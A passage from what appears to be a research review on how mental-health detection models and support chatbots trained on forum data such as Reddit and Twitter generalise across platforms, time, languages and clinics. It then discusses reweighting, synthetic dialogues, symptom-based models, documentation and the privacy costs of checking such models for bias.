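On the tweets, the models chose the correct label only 41% to 46% of the time, while answering "normal" every time would have been right 44% of the time. Their calibration errors, which measure the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, imply that the models were about 95% confident on average. A clinic or website therefore could not rely on low confidence to show that a model was performing poorly.

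The labels probably account for much of the drop. Neither test set had labels for mental illness, so Pall and Yadav converted emotion labels, counting sadness and disappointment as depression, fear as anxiety, and anger and annoyance as stress. A model that had learned to recognise depression would be right not to flag a comment from someone disappointed by a film, but this test would count that as a miss.

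The fourth model reached an AUC of only 0.70, even though its developers had already trained it to recognise emotions in the same collection of Reddit comments that Pall and Yadav used for testing. Unfamiliarity with Reddit is therefore very unlikely to explain the low score. Further training on 10% of each test set (625 comments or 286 tweets) raised the average AUC by 0.216, perhaps largely because it taught the models what the new labels meant. The original training posts also came from several social media sites, so the tests didn't isolate the effect of changing platforms.

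*Cross-Platform Detection of Psychiatric Hospitalization via Social Media Data* (Nguyen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) avoided the labelling problem by using medical records. Its 268 participants, aged 15 to 35, shared their archives from Facebook, Twitter or Instagram, and 141 of them had a schizophrenia spectrum disorder. The team trained models to distinguish posts patients wrote in the six months before a psychiatric hospitalisation from posts by healthy volunteers.

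The average F1 score was 0.72 when the training and test data came from the same platform and 0.43 when they came from different ones. Patients made up 52% of the Facebook users, 31% of the Instagram users and 14% of the Twitter users. If the scores measure detection of patients, a model that flagged everybody would average about 0.47 on the cross-platform tests, which is higher than the 0.43 the trained models achieved.

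The study included only seven patients with usable Twitter data, so the results involving Twitter are very uncertain. But many participants had shared data from more than one platform, so Nguyen and colleagues could compare each person's posts across platforms. The same person's posts on two platforms were less alike than different people's posts on one platform. The rankings of which words and other features best predicted hospitalisation were also almost uncorrelated between platforms. So even with sound diagnoses, a model may learn patterns specific to how ill people behave on Facebook.

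*StressRoBERTa* (2025) is an apparent counterexample, reporting an F1 score of 82% for detecting stress on Twitter after training on Reddit discussions of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. But the Reddit stage was continued training on text, which developers normally follow with fine-tuning on labelled examples of the final task. If the model also learned from labelled tweets, its score shows that Reddit text can help prepare a model for Twitter, but not that a detector trained only on Reddit would work there.

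### Over time

A diagnosis that someone disclosed years ago may no longer describe them, since depression often comes in episodes and treatment can help. But datasets built on self-disclosure usually attach one permanent label to everything a person posts.

For *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze collected newer tweets from the people in CLPsych, which covered 2012 to 2015. They could do this for 444 of the 477 depressed users but only 172 of the 872 controls. One of the researchers read up to 30 tweets per person from each period and looked for signs of depression, using standard diagnostic criteria and knowledge of how people discuss mental health online.

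| Period | Depressed users reviewed | At least some evidence of depression | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 215 | 76% | 63% |
| 2015–2018 | 107 | 46% | 26% |
| 2018–2021 | 79 | 39% | 20% |

These percentages are rough. The reader saw only the tweets that had most increased a model's estimate of depression, and two other people who checked a sample agreed with the reader's judgements only fairly to moderately well. People can also stop tweeting about their depression while they are still depressed.

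Harrigian and Dredze also trained a simple word-based model on each period and tested it on all three. These are the AUC scores.

| Trained on | Tested on 2012–2015 | Tested on 2015–2018 | Tested on 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2015–2018 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 2018–2021 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The scores fell surprisingly little. Suppose that depressed users who show no signs of it look just like controls, so the model can only guess about them. If 76% of the depressed group show signs and the overall AUC is 0.71, the AUC for those who show signs must be about 0.78. When their share drops to 39%, the overall AUC should be about 0.61 (0.39 × 0.78 + 0.61 × 0.5), but it was 0.68.

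One explanation is that the reader missed many people who were still depressed. Another, which worries Harrigian and Dredze more, is that the model had learned lasting traits of people who disclose a diagnosis. People in the depressed group were unusually willing to tweet about subjects such as sex, drug use and family conflict. A model that relied on this openness could identify them whether or not they were currently depressed, and would probably miss depressed people who are more reserved.

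The model trained on 2012–2015 data did as well on later tweets as models trained on those later tweets, probably because the older labels were more accurate. Newer posts therefore make better training data only if someone also checks whether the people who wrote them are still ill.

Old text also causes problems because words change in meaning. During the COVID-19 pandemic, someone who wrote that they were "isolating" might have been following health advice rather than withdrawing from friends. *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media* (2022) warns that classifiers become less accurate as language changes, and that few studies check this because repeated measurements of people's mental health are hard to obtain.

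Many forum datasets are old. SMHD ends in 2017, Low's dataset in 2020 and COPES in 2021. Posts from 2021 or earlier contain nothing about ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, so they can't show how people describe relying on it for comfort or how other members respond. They also predate the July 2022 launch of 988, the short number for the US crisis line. Reddit's limits on access give researchers a reason to keep using the old datasets, and *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* (2025) reports new limits on Twitter too.

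### Between languages and cultures

Large language models can detect distress in several languages without training on a forum in each one. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on eight datasets, mostly from Twitter, in six languages. The table gives F1 scores for GPT-4o and Ministral 8B, a much smaller open model, both prompted to reason step by step. The second column gives the best score each dataset's creators reported, usually for a model trained on that dataset.

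| Dataset | Earlier model | GPT-4o | Ministral 8B | GPT-4o after translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, depression | not reported | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Thai, depression | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Thai, suicidal thoughts | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Bengali, depression | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Portuguese, suicidal thoughts | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Arabic, suicidal thoughts | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
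| Arabic, depression | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Spanish, suicidal thoughts | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.77 |

The choice of model mattered more than the language. GPT-4o's scores were all between 0.84 and 0.95, while Ministral's never exceeded 0.51. All seven models are now outdated, so current ones may well do better.

The gaps between rows are weak evidence about the languages, because each dataset had its own rules for labelling posts. Some of the tasks may also be easy. On the Arabic depression dataset, a simple model based on word frequencies scored 0.95, the same as GPT-4o, so a handful of words may be enough to separate the two classes. The test included no English data, so it doesn't measure how much worse the models do in other languages than in English.

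For the last column, Raihan and colleagues translated each post into English and back to test whether machine translation could supply data for languages that have little. They report that scores fell by different amounts across languages, and more sharply for Spanish and Arabic. But on all eight datasets in the table, GPT-4o's score fell by exactly 0.07 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by exactly 0.06. Datasets this different would normally produce more varied losses, so the translation results need confirmation before anyone relies on them.

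Models can perform differently across countries even when the platform stays the same. Abdelkadir and colleagues (2024) took models built on standard depression datasets and tested them on Twitter users from seven countries. The models did worse for users in the Global South than for those in the Global North, and newer language models reduced the gap but didn't close it. Differences in language, culture or who uses Twitter in each country could explain the gap.

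Jin and colleagues used MATCHA to compare Chinese posts on Weibo with English posts on Twitter. The Weibo users had given explicit evidence of bipolar disorder, depression, generalised anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and the Twitter users had reported the same conditions. The comparison covered word use, posting times, symptoms and life events. On all four measures, people with different conditions on one platform generally resembled each other more than they resembled people with the same condition on the other platform.

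Relative to each platform's controls, the Weibo users showed larger increases in words for negative emotion, anxiety and sadness. They also focused more on the present, whereas the Twitter users focused more on the past. A model trained to recognize depression on Twitter could therefore find the signs in different proportions on Weibo, even with perfect translation.

The study's design probably makes the platforms look more different than they are. For word use, Jin and colleagues compared every Weibo group with the same Weibo controls, so anything unusual about those controls, such as how often they mention hot pot, affects all the groups in the same way. Some users also belonged to more than one Weibo group. For symptoms and life events, the team trained separate classifiers for Chinese and English, which may make different mistakes. Posting times don't depend on a classifier, but they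 reflect when people in each country work and sleep. Jin and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of culture from those of platform, language and how they found users.

Signs of distress are hard to compare across languages, as pronouns show. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis*, had 789 Weibo users complete a depression questionnaire and then predicted their scores from 117 categories of words. The best model did not include first-person singular pronouns, although many English studies treat them as an important sign. It did include second-person plural pronouns, which depressed users wrote more often, the opposite of the English pattern.

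Lyu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result on "I". Depressed people on Weibo often leave out the subject of a sentence, which Chinese grammar allows. Chinese speakers also sometimes use first-person pronouns to express closeness to the listener rather than to refer to themselves.

MATCHA seems to contradict this finding. In posts from the depression communities, the share of words that were "I" was 7.5 percentage points higher than in the controls' posts. But Jin and colleagues counted pronouns after translating the posts into English, and a translator has to add "I" where the Chinese sentence has no subject. Also, their controls were people who had posted about everyday subjects, whereas Lyu's team compared Weibo users with different questionnaire scores. Lyu's model was weak, with a correlation of 0.33 between predicted and actual scores. "I" did correlate with depression in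 that study, but not after correction for the number of tests. The safest conclusion is that a model that depends on "I" needs testing before anyone uses it in Chinese, as it does before anyone uses it for Black Americans.

### From forum to clinic

Few studies in this field involve patients. Researchers seldom confirm diagnoses clinically, as Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images*. A model trained on self-disclosure labels can therefore match those labels closely without anyone knowing how well it detects illness.

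Ernala and colleagues (2019) trained models to detect schizophrenia, using substitutes for a clinical diagnosis as labels, such as users' own statements that they had the condition. The models did well on held-out data of the same kind but poorly on patients with clinical diagnoses. Harrigian and Dredze cite this study as evidence that people who disclose a condition online differ systematically from the wider population of people who have it.

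The patients may have used social media differently or written about other subjects, so poor results on them don't prove that the disclosed diagnoses were false. Patients' posts can still contain signs of illness. Nguyen and colleagues cite two models, one of them by Ernala's team, that were trained on users with confirmed schizophrenia spectrum disorders rather than on people who had announced a diagnosis. The models reached AUCs of 0.75 and 0.82.

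Clinicians can improve labels somewhat without meeting the people being labelled. For *CNSocialDepress* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025), four researchers with expertise in psychology reviewed posts by 233 Weibo users without seeing the original labels. Their judgements differed from some of those labels, which relied on self-disclosure for the depressed group. But the reviewers still depended on what people chose to post, so a depressed person who wrote only about football would probably be labelled healthy.

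Xu, Lan and colleagues also note that people in East Asia may express emotions more freely online than face to face. If so, a model trained on Weibo posts could rely on openness that patients don't show in a consultation. The same may apply to models trained on pseudonymous Reddit posts.

A model's warnings would be less reliable in many clinics even if its error rates stayed the same, because training datasets often contain a much higher proportion of ill people than clinics do. Suppose a model detects 80% of depressed people and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, 89% of the people it flags are depressed. In a clinic where 10% of patients are depressed, only 47% of the people it flags are, so most of its warnings are false alarms.

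### What this means for chatbots

None of these studies tested a chatbot's replies to people in distress. The performance drops in older detection models may overstate the problem for general-purpose chatbots, which learn from many platforms and languages. Raihan's results are the closest guide because they include GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, which recognised most cases in six languages without fine-tuning on any of the datasets.

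Detection scores don't measure what a chatbot recommends after it recognises distress. A chatbot that recognises distress in Thai might still recommend an American crisis line, a treatment that isn't available in Thailand or a frank talk with parents in a family where that would cause more trouble.

LLUMI, a dialogue system trained on replies from r/SuicideWatch, provides a small direct test of whether forum-trained systems work elsewhere. Another language model rated its answers to counselling questions from a different source about as highly as GPT-4's. This suggests that a chatbot trained on one forum can still reply well to people outside it.

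A stronger test would compare a chatbot before and after training on forum replies, using messages from that forum, another platform, another language and a clinic. People from each setting would rate the replies without knowing which version wrote them. If training improved the replies to Reddit users but made those to clinic patients worse, the chatbot would have learned habits that suit the forum but not the clinic. If the replies improved equally in every setting, it would have learned something more general about supporting people.

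## What reduces the skew and what it costs

Developers can address the skew when they choose whose posts to collect, weight those posts, train a model and test it. The later steps are usually cheaper, but they can't add people who are missing from the data.

### Choosing people before looking for illness

Most forum datasets start with people who announce a diagnosis or join a support community. In *Mental Health Surveillance over Social Media with Digital Cohorts*, Amir, Dredze and Ayers (2019) started instead with a random sample of Twitter users. They used software to estimate each person's age group, gender, race or ethnicity and location, and dropped everyone outside the United States. They then ran classifiers for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder on the remaining 48,000 people.

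A sample drawn this way doesn't depend on who is vocal about illness. A developer can also compare it with the census and add people from underrepresented groups before anyone's diagnosis influences who is selected. Amir and colleagues did not make this adjustment, and their cohort had too many young adults and far too few teenagers. Their demographic estimates may have been too inaccurate for close matching anyway, with average F1 scores of 0.28 for age and 0.41 for race and ethnicity.

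The classifiers flagged 30.2% of the cohort for depression, while the official American figure was 6.7%. Some of the excess may be real, because the official figure covers only major depressive episodes and the cohort was younger than the population. But false alarms could easily account for most of it. If 6.7% of the cohort were depressed and the classifiers detected 80% of them, a false-alarm rate of about 27% would produce the 30.2%, and fewer than one in five of the people flagged would have depression.

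The team trained the depression classifier on 327 Twitter users who disclosed a diagnosis and an equal number of controls. The cohort removed one selection bias from the sample, but the classifier still had that bias from its training data. It also flagged Black and Hispanic users more often than White users, the reverse of the pattern in official figures. Amir and colleagues suggest that a model trained mostly on White users may be oversensitive to other groups' dialects, but also note that official figures may miss people who lack access to care.

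A training cohort would need better labels, for instance from questionnaires, which would make it expensive. It would also need to be large to include enough people with rarer conditions. At the official rate, a cohort of 48,000 would include about 3,200 people with depression, but only 240 with a condition that affects one person in 200. No method of sampling Twitter or Reddit users can reach people who use neither.

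### Giving scarce groups more weight

If a developer can't collect data from more people, they can give the existing examples from a scarce group more weight in training. Each example's weight is its group's share of the target population divided by that group's share of the data. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a dataset of 1,000 examples and the developer wants to raise that to 20%. Each of the group's 50 examples would get a weight of 4.

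| Group | Examples | Share of data | Target share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce group | 50 | 5% | 20% | 4 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 950 | 95% | 80% | 0.84 | 800 |

Unequal weights make any estimate from the data less certain. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

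1,000² / (50 × 4² + 950 × 0.842²) ≈ 679

An average over the weighted data is therefore about as uncertain as one from 679 equally weighted examples. The scarce group still has only 50 examples, and if five of them are mislabeled, they now count as 20 errors. A group with no examples cannot be weighted, because the formula would divide by zero.

Reweighting can also make predictions worse. *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues, 2019) used tweets from 6 million people to predict four health measures in American counties, including suicide rates and life satisfaction. It estimated users' age, gender, income and education from their language, then weighted them to match each county's census figures.

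Without weights, the average correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.640. Weighting by education raised it slightly, to 0.648, but weighting by age lowered it to 0.487. Weighting by any of the combinations of traits the team tried also lowered it, to between 0.473 and 0.627. One reason was that some counties had only about 100 users, so a few people in a rare group could receive very large weights. Another was that the software pulled its estimates towards the average, which made the sample look less varied than it was.

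The team then merged groups with too few people, moved extreme weights closer to 1 and stretched the demographic estimates to match survey data on Twitter users. After these changes, the share of variation that the predictions explained rose by an average of 17.8% over the unweighted model. The recommended version corrects for income and education but not for age, although age was one of the largest differences between the sample and the population. Giorgi and colleagues also chose their settings by comparing results on the same four measures, which may exaggerate the gain. They predicted county averages rather than illness in individuals.

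Another kind of reweighting gives each combination of group and diagnosis its own weight. Suppose clinic records cover 500 patients in each of two groups, with 100 diagnoses in the first and 50 in the second. If diagnosis were unrelated to group, each group would have 75. A diagnosed patient in the first group therefore gets a weight of 75/100, or 0.75, and one in the second gets 75/50, or 1.5. The same calculation gives the weights for patients without a diagnosis.

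This method has worked well in some clinical datasets. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, a scoping review, describes a postpartum depression model in which the method cut the gap in detection rates from 19 percentage points to 2. In *Assessing machine learning for fair prediction of ADHD in school pupils*, it raised the ratio of the two groups' favourable prediction rates from between 0.15 and 0.60 to about 1, and the models' AUC stayed above 0.85.

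Equal rates are a sensible goal only if the groups are equally ill, and medical records may not show whether they are. *Preparing for the bedside*, which also concerns postpartum depression, warns that the rates in its hospital's records probably reflect who received treatment. Amir and colleagues cite government figures showing that 46.3% of White Americans with a mental illness had received treatment, compared with 29.8% of Black Americans. If the two groups were equally ill, a target based on treatment records would set the Black rate at about 64% of the White rate.

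Correcting for one trait can also harm fairness on another. In *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*, weighting patients by the deprivation of their neighbourhood increased racial bias, and weighting them by language introduced a new bias. That study was not about mental health, where there is less evidence. *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* found that only a handful of studies in psychiatry had tried to counteract bias.

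### Looking beyond social media

A developer could instead use clinical notes, interviews or essays. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 such datasets, published between 2004 and 2025, and found some of the same gaps. English accounted for 62.2% of the datasets and Chinese for 17.8%, and none was in a language with few digital resources. The team searched in English, which probably raised the English share somewhat. Depression appeared in 33 datasets and schizophrenia or early psychosis in five.

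Seven of the 45 are collections of forum writing, mostly from health sites, so even this review doesn't avoid forums entirely. Others cover narrow populations such as students, veterans, new mothers and seafarers. These can fill particular gaps, but simply pooling them will produce a mixture that matches no real population.

The language gap may be even wider in therapy transcripts. Malgaroli and colleagues reviewed 102 studies and found that 87.3% used only English conversations.

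These sources have better labels and descriptions. Many of the 45 datasets rely on a clinician's diagnosis or a standard questionnaire, and more than half include age and gender. However, collecting clinical text often requires patients' consent, an ethics board's approval and a lot of manual labelling. Puspo and colleagues found no English dataset from a clinic that anyone could use without an agreement. Gong, Dai and colleagues, who reviewed 229 datasets in *A Survey on Mental Health Datasets and Resources*, describe a "data crisis" in which researchers keep reusing a few open datasets because clinically meaningful ones are hard to collect and share.

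### Dialogues written by experts or by models

For a dialogue system, developers can write the training conversations themselves, as the Therabot team did after its forum-trained version failed. This lets them control the advice, but the conversations reflect the writers' views of good care. The Therabot team wrote the patients' lines as well as the therapist's, so the model learned how professionals expect patients to talk. Basing the conversations on treatment manuals doesn't remove this problem. If the trials behind the manuals enrolled few older people or immigrants, the techniques may suit those groups less well.

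Language models can write such dialogues far more cheaply. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten datasets that are human, partly human or synthetic. Its main human reference is ESConv, which contains 1,300 online chats between people seeking help and trained peer supporters. The table shows what share of the supporters' messages served each purpose in ESConv and four synthetic datasets.

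| Dataset | Questions | Affirmation | Suggestions | Self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv (human) | 23.8% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| CACTUS | 26.2% | 25.2% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| SimPsyDial | 17.6% | 17.1% | 49.0% | 0.1% |
| PsychEval | 47.4% | 2.0% | 46.6% | 0.1% |
| Dual Agent | 4.7% | 47.5% | 38.2% | 0.0% |

The lack of self-disclosure is probably due more to professional norms than to the text being synthetic. PsyDial, a dataset that keeps real counsellors' messages and regenerates only the patients', has a self-disclosure rate of just 1.2%. A low rate is also an advantage for a chatbot, which has no experiences to share. But replacing forum replies with synthetic counselling also replaces peer norms with professional ones, and people who go to forums may be looking for peers.

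The simulated patients are a bigger problem for representativeness. Their most common emotions were self-doubt, fear and anxiety, whereas the people in ESConv were most often neutral, grateful or hopeful. The course of distress over a conversation also varied less in every synthetic dataset than in ESConv. Generating more conversations in the same way may add new wording without adding new kinds of patient. *Feel the Difference?* (2025) similarly found that emotions varied more in real cognitive behavioural therapy sessions than in synthetic ones.

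Better prompts fixed only part of this. For each property they wanted to improve, Gong, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 conversations with the original prompt and 100 with a revised one. The revised prompts moved the start of recovery from about 26% of the way through the conversation to 38%, closer to the 56% in ESConv. But affirmation and suggestions still made up nearly 80% of the counsellor's messages. The counsellor's approach was also much less predictive of the patient's next emotional state than in ESConv, which suggests that the two sides were following a script more than responding to each other. None of three newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, closed even 15% of this gap.

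Synthetic dialogues can come closer to real ones if they start from real cases. *From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues* (2025) generated Chinese psychiatric interviews from patients' records. These interviews scored 0.79 for diversity, compared with 0.87 for real ones. The score measures how much the dialogues differ from one another, not whether they cover the right people. The records also exclude anyone who never reached a clinic.

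A developer might also ask a model to write posts for a group that the data lack. *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity* (2024) used GPT-3 to write 3,120 posts about causes of depression, specifying the writer's race and gender. The posts partly matched the pattern in human data. But a model may write what its training text associates with a group, which could reinforce the tendency, seen in several chatbots, to blame people's distress on their identity. Checking the posts for stereotypes requires real examples from the group, which the developer lacks.

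### Tying detection to symptoms

Training can also limit which clues a detection model uses. Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, built a model that judges depression from the nine symptoms in the PHQ-9. It works in three steps:

1. The team searched forum posts for phrases such as "can't sleep" and filtered out many false matches, including posts about somebody else's symptoms.
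2. They used the remaining posts to train nine classifiers, one for each symptom.
3. They froze these classifiers and trained a second model to judge whether a person was depressed from the classifiers' output alone.

The second model doesn't receive the post itself, so it has less chance to learn that depressed users in one dataset like a particular band. The team compared it with an ordinary BERT model, which could use anything in the text, on three Reddit datasets that choose people differently. RSDD and eRisk rely on stated diagnoses, while TRT compares members of r/depression with people from r/AskReddit, a general question forum. The table gives F1 scores for BERT and two versions of the symptom model, one that passes on a single score per symptom and another that passes on more detail.

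| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | Symptom scores | Detailed symptom output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | eRisk | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| TRT | RSDD | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| RSDD | eRisk | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| RSDD | TRT | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| eRisk | RSDD | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| eRisk | TRT | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The detailed version did significantly better than BERT in five of the six transfers and tied with it in the sixth. The largest gains came after training on TRT, where BERT had probably learned to tell r/depression from r/AskReddit. When Nguyen, Yates and colleagues added one extra signal that the model could learn freely, its score when trained on TRT and tested on RSDD fell from 0.35 to 0.21, about the same as BERT's. This is good evidence that the restriction itself prevented shortcuts.

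The tradeoff is lower accuracy when the training and test posts come from the same dataset. In that setting, BERT beat the detailed version by 0.82 to 0.77 on TRT and by 0.71 to 0.55 on eRisk. Scores on datasets other than the training one are also still low. On RSDD, a much simpler program that only counted symptom phrases also reached 0.35, so the neural network did not improve the best result in that transfer.

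All three datasets come from Reddit, so the experiment provides little evidence about clinics or other platforms. It also has no results by race, age or gender. The symptom phrases came from forum members' English posts, and the classifiers did worse on hand-labelled examples of fatigue (0.62) and loss of interest (0.54) than on changes in eating (0.87). The model might therefore still miss someone who expresses depression mainly as exhaustion. If a group's posts reveal little about their symptoms, as may be true of Black Americans on Facebook, basing a model on those symptoms can't recover the missing information.

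Other methods build fairness into training. Junias and colleagues tried two with their older network. One penalised unequal losses and flagged nearly everyone. The other, which concentrates on whichever group the model currently performs worst on, kept a better balance between fairness and accuracy. Both improved detection among Hispanic participants, but that group included only three depressed people, so the improvement means little. *U-Fair* (Cheong, Bangar and Kalkan, 2025) trained a model to predict the separate items of the PHQ-8, a version of the questionnaire without the item on suicidal thoughts, and weighted the items differently for men and women. This improved both fairness and accuracy, but predicting several items at once did not help consistently and sometimes made results worse.

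After training, a developer can still add prompts meant to reduce bias, but in one of the larger tests these left most of the measured gap in place.

### Documentation and results by group

These remedies are hard to judge without knowing who is in the data. Useful documentation for a forum dataset would list the communities and dates it covers, what each label means, how many people each filter removed, and whatever the developers know about the posters' age, sex, ethnicity, language and country. It would also state whether the posters agreed to take part. With this information, a clinic for older adults could see that a dataset has almost nobody over 65 and choose another.

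Researchers have adopted these practices unevenly. About a fifth of the studies in Bleuze's review, most of which used social media, reported any demographic information. Malgaroli and colleagues reviewed 102 studies of therapy and assessment conversations, of which 39.2% did. Those researchers could usually have asked their participants, so anonymity explains only part of the missing information. Only four of the 102 studies tested a model on outside data, and eight shared their data. Puspo and colleagues report that most papers on the datasets they reviewed don't explain why they chose their diagnostic tool, and a few don't say how they assigned labels.

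Developers also need to report results for each group, but many datasets include too few people to do this reliably. If a model detects 80% of the 50 depressed people in a group, the true rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 91%. With 500 people, the range narrows to about 76% to 84%. Malgaroli and colleagues recommend deliberately recruiting extra people from underrepresented groups until the estimates for them are reliable. This clearly improves testing, but training on equal numbers can have drawbacks. Balancing one Twitter dataset narrowed a racial gap mostly by lowering White men's scores.

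Members of the affected communities can catch mistakes that numbers alone won't reveal, such as a label that misreads a joke or a helpful-sounding reply that would offend the people it is for, if they see the labels and sample replies before release. Aquilina and colleagues did part of this when they paid veterans, fathers and other groups to judge distress in posts from their own forums. It is unclear how many developers do the same. Gong, Dai and colleagues found that even clinicians often join a dataset project late and play a limited part, so review by forum members is probably rarer.

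### The conflict with privacy

Reddit users write under pseudonyms, partly to keep their posts from being traced to them. To check a model for racial bias, a developer has to know or guess the users' race. A guess may be wrong, and a correct one creates sensitive information that the user chose not to give. The privacy risk is greatest for the groups that most need checking. A dataset may contain only one Hispanic veteran in her sixties with schizophrenia, and those details could be enough to identify her.

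Many users may not expect anyone to study their posts. Amir and colleagues note that people may not realise what years of posts reveal about them, and have not given explicit consent for researchers to analyse those posts together. They suggest removing identifying details, or keeping only numerical summaries of each person's writing and discarding the text. The second option protects people better but makes errors harder to find, because nobody can reread a post to see whether its label was right.

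Collecting data with consent would solve much of this. Amir and colleagues mention Our Data Helps, a programme for donating data to research, and Owen and colleagues propose that platforms invite users to share a post with researchers as they publish it. Donors could state their own age and race and fill in a questionnaire, which would replace demographic guesses and self-disclosure labels. But volunteers are a self-selected group too, and people who distrust researchers or fear exposure would be the least likely to take part. Donated datasets also tend to be small. Rai's study had 868 consenting participants with stated race and PHQ-9 scores, whereas SMHD, which was collected without asking users for consent, has more than 20,000 diagnosed users.

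A sensible compromise is to train on forum text without guessing anyone's demographics, then test the model on a few thousand volunteers who have supplied theirs. This would show whether the model makes more errors for some groups without profiling forum members. However, the developer would still lack the demographic data needed to reweight the training text, and using that text without consent would remain a problem.

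Institutions can share clinical data more safely through secure facilities, where researchers analyse records without taking copies away. Gong, Dai and colleagues also suggest federated learning, in which each hospital trains a model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Both approaches protect patients' privacy and allow tests at more than one site, but neither adds data from people who never sought treatment.

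### Whether to keep forum data

One reason to keep forum text is that it includes people whom clinics miss. Another is that members describe their symptoms in detail. When Nguyen, Yates and colleagues removed posts from mental-health subreddits while training their symptom classifiers, the average F1 score dropped by nearly 0.23. Removing SMHD's posts, which are about other subjects, lowered it by only 0.02. The alternatives also have gaps. A general chatbot trained without examples of how people talk about despair online might be worse at recognising it.

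The first reason to exclude forum posts is consent. Users wrote them for one another, and some would object to a company building a product from what they wrote at their lowest point. Their replies also follow norms that make sense between peers but not for a chatbot, and a few communities encourage dangerous behaviour. Filters can remove the worst of this material, but every filter also excludes some people from the data.

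The strength of these arguments depends on how the data is used. Posts are hard to replace for detecting distress because they show how people describe it before they see a doctor. Replies are easier to replace in a dialogue system because experts can write better ones, although this is very expensive and loses some of the shared experience that forum members value. A developer could therefore use posts to train a chatbot to recognize distress but exclude forum replies from the examples it learns to imitate. This would not settle the question of consent, and the chatbot would still learn little about how people outside the forums describe their distress.
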